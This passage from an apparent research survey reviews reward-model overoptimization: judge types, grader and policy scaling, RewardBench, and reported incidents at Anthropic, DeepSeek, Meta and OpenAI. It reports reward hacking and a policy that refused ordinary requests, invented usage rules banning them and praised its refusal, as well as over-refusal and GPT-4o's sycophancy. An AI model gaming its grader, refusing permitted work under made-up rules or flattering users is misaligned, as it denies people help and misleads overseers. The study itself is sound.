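The stories themselves are another reason for caution. Raychev and colleagues found that 94% of the stories in the best outputs of a 4-billion-parameter policy, trained against an answer-only judge of the same size, opened with the same line. The gold judge compares only two stories at a time, so it cannot penalize a line for recurring across the collection, which a person reading all the stories would notice at once.

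### Reasoning judges and answer-only judges

The judges that reason before answering were more accurate than the answer-only judges at every size on pairs of human-written stories, but they usually did worse as graders in training. Raychev and colleagues compared the two types in eight matched settings, and the answer-only judge produced the higher peak Elo in seven. The exception was the setting with the smallest policy, which had 0.6 billion parameters. The answer-only judge's average lead was 126 Elo.

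| Policy parameters | Judge parameters | Lead of answer-only judge at the peak, in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 |

In five of the eight settings, the lead was larger than the uncertainty from having a limited number of comparisons. Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more of their progress by the end, an average of 130 Elo, compared with 60 for the other policies. One run showed clear overoptimization even though the policy and judge each had 4 billion parameters, a size ratio of 1. Between steps 320 and 460, the judge's rating of the policy rose from 1808 to 1972, while the gold judge's rating fell from 803 to 501. The two judges'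 ratings are on separate scales, so only the directions can be compared.

Larger judges also helped less reliably when the judges reasoned. Training with the 14-billion-parameter reasoning judge gave an average of 1437 over the five best checkpoints, compared with 1488 for the 8-billion-parameter one.

A related experiment used snapshots of a single 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge from different points in its training. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step snapshot trained a better policy than the 300-step one. Both had the same number of parameters and the same starting point, so a disclosure that gave only those facts would not distinguish them.

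Reasoning alone may not explain the result, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The answer-only judges learned by imitating the gold judge's labels, while the reasoning judges learned through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. Because that reward depended only on the final verdict, a reasoning judge could learn arguments that happened to give the right answer on human-written stories but failed on the policy's unusual ones.

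The gold judge was an answer-only model, which might favor policies trained by judges like it. To check, the experimenters had a different Qwen3 model, with 235 billion total parameters, compare stories from the two types of run. It preferred the answer-only judge's policy in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 42% to 63%), which is too few comparisons to confirm or refute the advantage. This second judge was also an answer-only model from the same family, and the check did not test the effect of judge size.

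#### The opposite result at Meta

Liu and colleagues found that policies trained against reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters kept improving throughout training, as measured by the gold judge's scores. Policies trained against non-reasoning judges collapsed, even when those judges had 14 billion parameters.

The results may differ because of how the judges learned to reason. Liu and colleagues used a reasoning model as the gold judge and first trained the small judges to imitate its written reasoning. When they skipped that step and used only reinforcement learning, as Raychev and colleagues had, the reasoning judges led to the same kind of overoptimization as the non-reasoning ones. In both studies, the best judges were trained to imitate the gold judge's output, which was a bare verdict in Raychev and colleagues' study and a verdict with its reasoning in Liu and colleagues'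 study.

More reasoning also helped. Liu and colleagues trained three versions of an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote different amounts before scoring:

| Reasoning effort | Average tokens of reasoning | Agreement with gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

Agreement here is corrected for chance, and 100 is a perfect match. The low-effort judge led to the worst overoptimization and the high-effort judge to the best gold scores. With the parameter count fixed, more computation per verdict therefore had much the same effect as a larger judge. It also required a lot of hardware. By default, the experimenters used 32 GPUs to train the policy and another 32 to run the reasoning judge.

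But bad answers could still earn high gold scores. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs of an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The policy refused ordinary requests, invented usage rules that banned them, and added a note praising the refusal. Once, when a user asked for a short essay about personal habits, it replied that the platform did not allow it to write text.

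The gold judge rated such responses highly, even after the experimenters rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which preferred this policy's answers to those of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative writing part of a newer version of ArenaHard.

This is close to the adversarial Goodhart that Gao and colleagues expected only from more capable models. The Llama policy need not have planned anything, since reinforcement learning can find such a strategy by trial and error. The scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, which is consistent with the policy finding the strategy by chance. The gold judge missed the problem even though it was many times larger than both the policy and the judge used in training. If nobody had read the outputs, the experiment would have appeared to show that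 a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge avoids overoptimization.

### Larger policies with the same grader

Gao and colleagues found in 2022 that a larger policy gains less from a given reward model but peaks at almost the same KL distance. Their policies had up to 6 billion parameters, while later experiments go up to 200 billion.

Hou and colleagues trained policies of 9 to 200 billion parameters against a 32-billion-parameter reward model. From the smallest policy to the largest, the ratio of reward model size to policy size fell from 3.6 to 0.16, and the average gain on mathematics, science and programming benchmarks fell from 4.4 points to 1.9. At first sight, the reward model seems too small for the larger policies.

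The same study contains evidence against that reading. The gain also shrank as the policy grew with a 200-billion-parameter reward model, which was never smaller than the policy. A simpler explanation is that large policies start with higher scores and have less to gain. Hou and colleagues also suspect inaccurate rewards, which would affect all the policies but leave a strong one with fewer useful corrections.

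These results support the first half of the 2022 finding, that larger policies gain less. They provide little evidence on the second half, because Hou and colleagues measured improvement on benchmarks, not the distance at which quality peaked. In their longer runs with the 9-billion-parameter policy, reward kept rising after benchmark scores leveled off, but they did not report such curves for the larger policies.

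The creative writing experiment provides the strongest evidence that larger policies exploit a grader sooner. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, story quality peaked near step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter policy and near step 320 for the 4-billion one. The two smaller policies peaked near the end of the recorded training. Each step used 192 prompts with two stories per prompt, so the 8-billion-parameter policy had written about 50,000 stories by its peak and the 4-billion one about 123,000. The 8-billion-parameter policy still reached the highest peak quality of the four.

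With an answer-only judge of the same size, the 8-billion-parameter policy did not peak until step 450. Changing the judge delayed the decline so much that policy size alone is unlikely to have caused the early decline. The result fits a combined effect, in which a larger policy finds a judge's flaws faster, but only when those flaws are easy to reach.

The 8-billion-parameter policy's peak at an earlier step does not necessarily contradict the 2022 result, which compared KL distances. If that policy moved farther per step, both policies could have peaked at the same distance. In Gao and colleagues' own runs, however, the larger policy moved less per step. Raychev and colleagues' surviving KL records are too heavily processed to show whether the two policies peaked at the same distance. They also ran each policy size only once with each type of judge.

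#### Three policies under one weak grader

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found no such acceleration at larger sizes. The work comes from Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations. They trained Qwen2.5 policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. GPT-4o-mini graded every answer against a rubric, and those grades were the reward. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o-mini's size, so the size ratios are unknown, but all three policies had the same grader.

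As a stronger reference, the experimenters used a panel of three frontier models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 steps, they took the rubric criteria that the policy had newly satisfied according to GPT-4o-mini and calculated the share, weighted by importance, that all three panel models rejected. This exploitation rate measures how much of the policy's latest apparent progress is false.

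At all three policy sizes, the rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points during training. The panel scored the larger policies higher, as expected, but a similar share of their new credit was false.

The panel's score peaked at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter policy, step 200 for the 14-billion one and step 400 for the 32-billion one. The largest policy's run ended at step 400, so its score might have peaked later with more training. These results don't support the idea that larger policies peak sooner.

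| Study | Policy parameters | Fixed grader | Effect of a larger policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 1.2 and 6 billion | 12 million or 3 billion | Smaller gain, peak at nearly the same KL distance |
| Hou and colleagues | 9 to 200 billion | 32 or 200 billion | Smaller gain on reasoning benchmarks |
| Raychev and colleagues | 0.6 to 8 billion | 4 billion, answer-only | Higher quality, no early peak |
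| Raychev and colleagues | 0.6 to 8 billion | 4 billion, reasoning | Highest peak for the largest policy, but much earlier |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | 7, 14 and 32 billion | GPT-4o-mini, size unpublished | Higher quality, similar rise in false credit |

Changing the grader had a much larger effect than changing the policy. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter policy with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the exploitation rate on medical questions climbed from 39% to 65%. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b kept most or all of its gain to the end.

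The stronger grader may be larger, but the two models also differ in training and in how much they reason, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of size. Before choosing them, the experimenters measured how often several candidates agreed with the panel on medical criteria. The 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss agreed 92.1% of the time and the 20-billion version 90.4%, so six times the parameters added less than 2 percentage points. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion total parameters, more than the smaller gpt-oss model, agreed only 61.9% of the time, mostly because it gave credit too easily.

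## Whether higher reported accuracy makes a better training signal

Meta expected any improvement in Llama 2's reward model to lead directly to a better chat model. If that holds in general, readers can judge a reward model by its published accuracy without knowing its size. Since 2024, the published accuracy has often been a score on RewardBench.

### How the two RewardBench tests work

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench because disagreement among annotators capped accuracy on older test sets, such as OpenAI's summaries and Anthropic's dialogues, at about 60% to 70%. In each RewardBench pair, one response is better for a reason people can check, such as a bug in the other response's code, so a good reward model could in principle score 100%.

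RewardBench measures pairwise accuracy on 2,985 pairs: 358 for ordinary chat, 456 for harder chat, 740 for safety and 1,431 for reasoning. Some pairs are very easy, such as a group in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote the good responses and a far weaker 7-billion-parameter model wrote the bad ones. The original overall score also included older test sets at half weight, but later comparisons often leave them out. The 34-billion-parameter Starling reward model scores 81.4% with them and 82.7% without, so even two RewardBench scores may not be comparable.

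*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model has to score one correct response above three wrong ones, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked a chatbot. The six domains are factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. The ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well there if it scores every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favoring one right answer. *RewardEval* has almost the same abstract and seems to be the same benchmark under a new name.

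Reward models score about 20 points lower on the second test than on the first, and the format alone could account for much of that drop. A model that is right on 90% of pairs would pick the correct response 73% of the time (0.9³) if it had to get three independent comparisons right.

*Skywork-Reward-V2*, from July 2025, reports top scores of 97.8% on RewardBench and 86.5% on RewardBench 2, both from an experimental 8-billion-parameter model by Skywork AI. Newer models may have scored higher since. RewardBench has almost no room left for improvement, and Skywork AI found that as models rose from about 80% to over 90% on it, their scores on newer tests did not consistently improve.

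### One reward model, five accuracies

Malik and colleagues tested some of their own reward models. One 8-billion-parameter model scored 85.9% on RewardBench, 68.4% on RM-Bench (which varies the style of the responses) and 68.0% on RewardBench 2. On two other test sets, it scored 62.9% for matching human votes and 60.8% for picking correct answers.

Those five accuracies for a single model span 25 points. The reported accuracy was 72.4% for InstructGPT's reward model in 2022, 63.2% for Llama 2's helpfulness model in 2023 and 92.0% for Nemotron-4's reward model in 2024. These figures span 29 points, but each comes from a different test set, so any trend across them would mostly reflect the difficulty of the tests.

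### Small new models against large old ones

Skywork AI trained eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and compared them with older, larger ones. The last column of the table averages scores on seven benchmarks, including the three shown individually.

| Reward model | Parameters | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 340 billion | 92.0 | – | 69.5 | – |
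| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 70 billion | 95.1 | 76.5 | 75.4 | 73.8 |
| Skywork V2, from Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 85.2 | 61.3 | 74.4 | 70.9 |
| Skywork V2, from Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 90.3 | 68.3 | 78.7 | 75.2 |
| Skywork V2, from Qwen3 | 8 billion | 93.7 | 78.2 | 82.6 | 79.3 |
| Skywork V2, from Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 96.4 | 84.1 | 92.8 | 85.8 |

The 8-billion-parameter model built from Llama 3.1 scores higher than both large models on every test they share. Below it, the ranking depends on the test. The smallest model scores 5 points higher than the 340-billion-parameter model on RM-Bench but 7 points lower on RewardBench. The 1.7-billion-parameter model has a higher average than the 70-billion-parameter model but scores lower on both RewardBench tests.

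Size still helps when the data stays the same. The Qwen3 models' average rises by a little over 2 points per doubling from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. But the two 8-billion-parameter models in the table, also trained on the same data, differ by 6.5 points because they started from different checkpoints.

Much of the gain over older models comes from better data. Skywork AI gathered 40 million public comparisons, checked them with a mix of human and automated labeling, and kept 26 million. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to the small starting set brought no improvement. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 checked comparisons outperformed the best 70-billion-parameter model.

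Labels also helped more when annotators checked the responses more carefully. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average score by 0.4 points, compared with 3.2 points when annotators followed a detailed protocol and had a search engine to check facts and a way to run code.

Malik and colleagues trained reward models of different sizes and from different starting checkpoints on the same data mixture. On RewardBench 2, a reward model built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.8%, and one built from the 70B Instruct model scored 76.1%. One built from the pretrained 8B model scored 64.9%. The choice of checkpoint changed the score more than twice as much as a nearly ninefold increase in size. Meta and NVIDIA had both used pretrained checkpoints for their largest reward models in 2024, though with other data.

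#### Reward models with 400 million parameters

*Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) makes the most extreme comparison. Its models with 400 million parameters averaged 86.4% on RewardBench, against 91.0% for a model 175 times as large. On reasoning, the small models scored slightly higher, 91.2% to 90.6%.

The 86.4% comes from three separate models, one each for chat, reasoning and safety. A single 400-million-parameter model trained for all three scored 75.6%. The small models also read both responses together and choose between them, whereas in the official test a model scores each response alone. Pan acknowledges that the results are not directly comparable.

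The averages are also not the official ones. The 70-billion-parameter model seems to be the Llama 3 reward model for which NVIDIA reported an average of 88.8%. Its average is higher here because Pan merged the two chat categories and apparently gave the easier one most of the weight. The experiment shows that a very small specialized model can do well on a narrow set of comparisons, but it doesn't show that such a model could replace a general reward model in training.

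### Accuracy predicts best-of-n better than PPO

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict results in two uses of a reward model. The policy in both was an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning only.

For best-of-n sampling, the policy generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven benchmarks, and each of 113 reward models selected the one it scored highest. Reward models with higher RewardBench 2 scores tended to select better responses, with a correlation of 0.87 (1 would be perfect).

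The team used PPO to train policies against 17 of the reward models, then scored those policies on nine benchmarks. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on the same benchmarks. The two result columns below use different benchmarks, so values can be compared only within a column.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the Tülu line, with matching prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
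| Three deliberately weak ones from the Tülu line | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two from the Tülu line, with other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Very low accuracy hurt the policy. Training against the worst reward model left the policy 16 points below where it started. But among the nine reward models in the first row, accuracy varied by 19 points while the resulting policies' scores varied by only 1.2. The best policy overall was trained against the second-least accurate reward model in that row.

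The reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest accuracy and gave the best results with best-of-16 sampling, yet they barely improved the policy in PPO. Changing the KL penalty did not fix this. Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should build a reward model from the same line of models as the policy, and should copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than download the model itself.

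Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct descend from the same pretrained model and differ only in later training, so the result does not establish an effect across model families. The team left out reward models with a different tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), which excluded families such as Qwen. Because Tülu and Llama learned nearly the same facts in pretraining, Meta's information mismatch is an unlikely cause. A difference in style is more plausible. Malik and colleagues found that reward models rank text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do, so a Llama-based reward model might push a Tülu policy toward Llama's habits, though they did not test that explanation.

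They also reported the best checkpoint from each run, so the flat results in the first row show how good a policy became but not how long it could have trained before its quality fell.

#### An earlier test with human voters

LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* describes a 2024 experiment in which Frick, Li and colleagues tried to predict training results, with people judging the trained policies. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models each selected from those responses. The team trained one policy on each reward model's selections and entered all nine policies in Chatbot Arena, which ranked them using 12,190 human votes. Their benchmark, PPE, measures reward models in 12 ways so that researchers can see which measurements predict such results.

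Human votes are a better standard than another model's scores. But the experiment used the reward models only as filters for DPO, so it can't show which measurements predict the outcome of online training. In Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, the three Llama-based reward models had the highest scores on the part of PPE that tests correctness, and PPE would have been as misleading as RewardBench 2.

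### Equal accuracy, different overoptimization

Reward models with the same size and starting point can still behave differently when a policy is optimized against them. For example, an intermediate checkpoint of Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judge trained a better policy than a later, more accurate one. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) studied this more systematically with ten reward models built from Llama 3 8B Instruct, reversing a different share of the training labels for each to vary its accuracy.

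Each of the ten reward models served in turn as the gold standard, with the other nine as proxies. For every pairing, the team compared the gain in gold reward from optimizing the proxy with the gain from optimizing the gold model directly. More accurate proxies generally did better, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, but proxies with similar accuracy could give quite different results. Under one gold model, the gold reward hardly fell as best-of-n optimization continued, while under another it fell with nearly every proxy.

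Accuracy would be enough if reward models made only independent random errors, the case called regressional Goodhart. If true rewards and errors both follow bell curves, Wen and colleagues' equations, which they solve numerically, reduce to a short formula for the share of any gain in proxy score that is real:

real share = sin²(π · (accuracy − 0.5))

Half of the gain is real at 75% accuracy, about three-quarters at 83%, and about nine-tenths at 90%. Wen and colleagues' best-of-n results included clear exceptions to this relationship, which suggests that the proxies also made systematic errors. Pairwise accuracy does not distinguish systematic errors from random ones.

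The choice of test pairs also affects how well accuracy predicts the outcome. For PPO, accuracy was a better predictor when the test compared good responses with middling ones, while for best-of-n it was better when the test compared middling responses with poor ones. PPO moves the policy further, so it depends more on whether the reward model can tell good responses apart, which is where Anthropic's reward models had been weakest.

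#### Which tests detect overoptimization

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) looked for a low-compute test for overoptimization. They tested 14 public reward models on mathematics problems, where a correct answer can stand in for the gold reward. For each reward model, they ran best-of-n with up to 1,024 answers per problem and fitted curves to the proxy and true rewards. They measured overoptimization as the area between the two curves divided by the area under the true-reward curve. This measure predicted PPO results well but required over 500,000 model runs per reward model.

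They then built 16 kinds of test and checked how much of the variation in that measure each one explained, for two policies. Three of them show the range:

| Correct answers in the test | Wrong answers in the test | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from a version of GPT-4 without RLHF | 3% and 1% |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 82% and 60% |
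| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | 94% and 84% |

RewardBench's mathematics pairs compare human solutions with machine-written ones. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could choose correctly by recognizing length or style. A policy's own answers don't differ so obviously. A RewardBench mathematics score therefore carries almost no information about overoptimization, even though the task has clear right answers.

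The tests that best predicted overoptimization were not the best predictors of PPO results, and Kim and colleagues warn against designing a benchmark around overoptimization alone. Their findings may also not extend to open-ended tasks, where nobody can check which response is right.

### Why training can be slow under an accurate grader

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still train the policy slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to low reward variance, which means that the responses the policy is likely to write all get nearly the same score. Each update to the policy is then small.

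Suppose one grader scores four responses 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, and another scores them 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Both rank the responses the same way, so they have the same pairwise accuracy, but the second grader's reward variance is 400 times as large. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the training time needed for a given improvement, which scales with the inverse cube root of the variance. That bound is about seven times as long for the first grader.

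Multiplying the first grader's scores by 20 would fix this example. Razin and colleagues therefore put all graders on a common scale in their experiments. The problem remains if most of a grader's scale separates terrible responses from acceptable ones, and the policy writes only acceptable ones.

They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several graders, with a public reward model as the ground truth. One grader kept the ground truth's exact ranking but had compressed scores. Two of the others differed in where their training comparisons came from:

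| Grader | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on other models' responses | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate grader improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, one imperfect grader worked better than training on the ground truth. With longer training, the true reward under imperfect graders leveled off sooner and sometimes fell. Variance therefore mattered most for how fast the policy improved early on, and accuracy mattered most for how far it could keep improving.

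The second row suggests that public benchmarks can mislead, because they also use other models' responses. The grader in that row would score higher than the first on such a benchmark, but graders like it trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

The best reward model also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues trained several policies against four public reward models with RewardBench scores from 65.4% to 90.9%, and no single reward model was best for all of them. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a perfect ranking always selects the best response in the sample. This helps explain why accuracy predicted best-of-n results better than PPO results.

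### A flaw in one response out of a thousand

Suppose a grader ranks responses perfectly, except that it gives top scores to a kind of bad response that makes up 0.1% of the policy's output. About 0.2% of random pairs include one of these responses, so the grader's pairwise accuracy is still about 99.8%. On a test with as many pairs as RewardBench, it would get about six wrong.

Best-of-n picks a flawed response whenever the sample contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ:

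| Responses sampled | KL distance | Chance of picking a flawed response |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.4% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.6% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 6.2% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% |

The calculation assumes that the responses are independent and that each has the same 0.1% chance of being flawed on every prompt. Flaws probably cluster on certain prompts, which lowers the share of prompts on which best-of-1,000 fails. If 1% of prompts produced flawed responses 10% of the time and the rest produced none, best-of-1,000 would fail on only about 1% of prompts.

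Malik and colleagues' best-of-n test used 16 responses, few enough for such a flaw to go almost unnoticed. Reinforcement learning can amplify it much more. The ideal policy under a KL penalty reweights each response by e^(score/β). Suppose β is 0.1 and flawed responses score 1 point higher than the others, which all score the same. The reweighting then favors flawed responses by about 22,000 to 1, and their share of the policy's output would rise from 0.1% to 96%, though a real run might stop long before that point.

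*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports that a reward model accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. This flaw may affect few of the test pairs used to measure accuracy, but a policy trained with the reward model can learn to add an apology to every response.

### What readers can infer from a published accuracy

An accuracy figure is most informative when compared with another from the same version of the same test. In one such comparison, NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter reward model scored 92.0% and its 70-billion-parameter one scored 88.8%. The larger model ranked the test's responses more accurately, so it was probably also the better filter for similar responses.

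An accuracy score well above chance suggests that a reward model is good enough to improve a policy through reinforcement learning, provided it suits that policy. A few more points on a public benchmark are weak evidence that the policy will be better, and even weaker evidence that it can train longer before its quality falls. Readers also can't infer a reward model's size from its accuracy, since an 8-billion-parameter model now outscores a 340-billion-parameter one.

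A reward model's accuracy on the policy's latest responses is more useful than its accuracy on a benchmark such as RewardBench, because the reward model will have to score similar responses next. The 67% that Anthropic reported for newly trained policies in 2022 is therefore more informative than a higher figure, such as 92%, on RewardBench.

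## Overoptimization that developers have reported, and how they limited it

Most of the evidence on overoptimization comes from experiments designed to produce it. Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI have also described cases from their own model development, and Meta has described looking for a case and finding none. All of these cases involve, or probably involve, a learned grader. Incidents in which a coding model tampers with a unit test, or writes a program that works only on the tested inputs, have no bearing on grader size because the check being exploited has no parameters.

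### Anthropic: therapy for every complaint

Early in the project behind Anthropic's 2022 paper, many policies gave the same exaggerated answers to any remotely sensitive question. If a user expressed any displeasure, such a policy might recommend therapy or other professional help.

Bai and colleagues found the cause by scoring helpfulness and harmlessness prompts separately. Their policy and reward model each had 52 billion parameters. They compared the reward model's scores for the policy's responses during training with its scores for responses in the comparison data. On harmlessness prompts, the policy's scores had reached the upper tail of the comparison data, where the reward model had been trained on few examples. On helpfulness prompts, the scores were still in the normal range. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimized for harmlessness and probably under-optimized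 for helpfulness.

Harmlessness was easier to learn because a policy only had to recognize a harmful request and decline it. The comparisons made this worse because crowdworkers who were trying to provoke bad behavior picked the more harmful response at each turn. The data therefore had few examples of thoughtful replies to harmful requests, so the reward model learned what to avoid but little about what to do instead.

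Anthropic partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. It also planned to have crowdworkers choose the best response, so that policies could learn to explain why a request was harmful. The reward model was already as large as the policy, and a larger one would not have supplied the missing examples.

Similar complaints followed other releases. In *Over Optimization*, Lambert cites a chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, and says such criticism was most prominent around Llama 2. He cautions against blaming RLHF alone, since the developer's data guidelines and the system prompt also affect refusals.

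### Meta: a second reward model and some bad poems

Meta checked for overoptimization with a more general reward model, trained on a variety of public comparisons. Touvron and colleagues saw no divergence between reward and human preferences, and suggested that repeated updates may have helped prevent it. But Meta had also mixed public comparisons into its main reward models, so they probably shared some training data and faults with the general one.

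The latest Llama 2-Chat's lead over ChatGPT was slightly smaller when GPT-4 was the judge than when Meta used its own reward models, though GPT-4 still preferred Llama 2-Chat more than 60% of the time. The difference could come from mild overoptimization or from ordinary disagreement between judges.

Meta did find that its third RLHF version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems, a decline that did not show up in the rising scores. The team noticed it by examining the model's answers. Meta had trained that version only on the best samples from the second, and it fixed the problem by adding top samples from all earlier versions. Touvron and colleagues treat the decline as forgetting, and nothing suggests that the policy was exploiting the reward model.

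### DeepSeek: higher reward, worse programming

*DeepSeek-R1* contains the clearest published example of overoptimization. Its graph of training with the helpfulness reward model shows the reward rising while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, falls. DeepSeek calls this reward hacking and says it is why they used preference rewards only in the last 400 steps of R1's training.

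With that limit, R1's final reinforcement learning stage seems to have gone well. R1's Codeforces rating rose from 1746 to 2029, and its score on AlpacaEval, a chat test judged by a language model, rose from 62.1 to 87.6. But the stage used rule-based rewards throughout, which could account for all of the programming gain and could even have hidden a small loss in the last 400 steps.

Another possible explanation for the graph is that the policy lost programming skill as it shifted toward chat, even though its chat answers really were improving. Human ratings of those answers over the same steps would distinguish the two explanations, but the graph doesn't include any. The accompanying text doesn't identify the policy. The helpfulness reward model was as large as R1, but DeepSeek did some preparatory work with a policy of about 30 billion parameters. If the graph came from that work, the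 reward model may have been more than 20 times the size of the policy.

R1's KL penalty was weak. Its coefficient was 0.001 in the first reinforcement learning stage, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so the penalty applied only to drift since the last replacement. The final stage kept most of these settings. The step limit probably did more than the penalty to contain overoptimization.

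### OpenAI: flattery and goblins

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, changed the system prompt on Sunday night to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

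A change in weights can do this even if no grader gets worse. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 points lower than a frank one, and the user-feedback signal scores it 0.5 points higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, flattery loses 0.14 points overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it gains 0.02, and the policy learns to flatter. (These numbers are invented.)

OpenAI's standard tests missed the problem. Its offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and decided to launch. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward signal used, so it was a poor way to find a flaw in that signal.

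Since then, OpenAI has promised to block launches over behavior problems even when the metrics look good, to give more weight to testers' impressions, and to test for sycophancy before deployment. Its account doesn't include the size of any grader. A larger grader trained on the same ratings would probably predict them better, including users' tendency to rate agreeable responses higher.

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their answers. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of goblins rose 175% after the model's launch. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so goblin mentions were about 78 times as frequent in its responses as in all others.

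Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* attributes the habit to a reward signal that scored answers with creature words higher than otherwise similar answers. The signal probably came from a learned grader, since there is no reason a unit test would favor goblins. The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality, which OpenAI warned can happen when a developer reuses a policy's outputs as fine-tuning or preference data.

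To fix the problem, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, according to its *Where the goblins came from*. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI employees noticed this as soon as they began testing the model in Codex, the company's coding tool. Replacing a flawed grader with a larger one would not have removed the habit from data that earlier models had already written.

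### How safeguards hide or replace the effect of size

Developers use several safeguards to get a good policy from an imperfect reward model. When these safeguards work, they also make the difference between a small reward model and a large one less visible.

#### Early stopping

When training Llama 2 with PPO, Meta used results on held-out prompts to decide when to stop. Under OpenAI's 2022 equation for reinforcement learning, stopping early can hide a reward model's weakness. The table reuses the earlier invented coefficients, with α = 1 for both reward models and β = 0.40 for the weaker and 0.30 for the stronger.

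| KL distance at which training stops | Gold reward, weaker reward model | Gold reward, stronger reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.45 | 1.58 |
| 20 | 1.79 | 2.46 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 3.09 |

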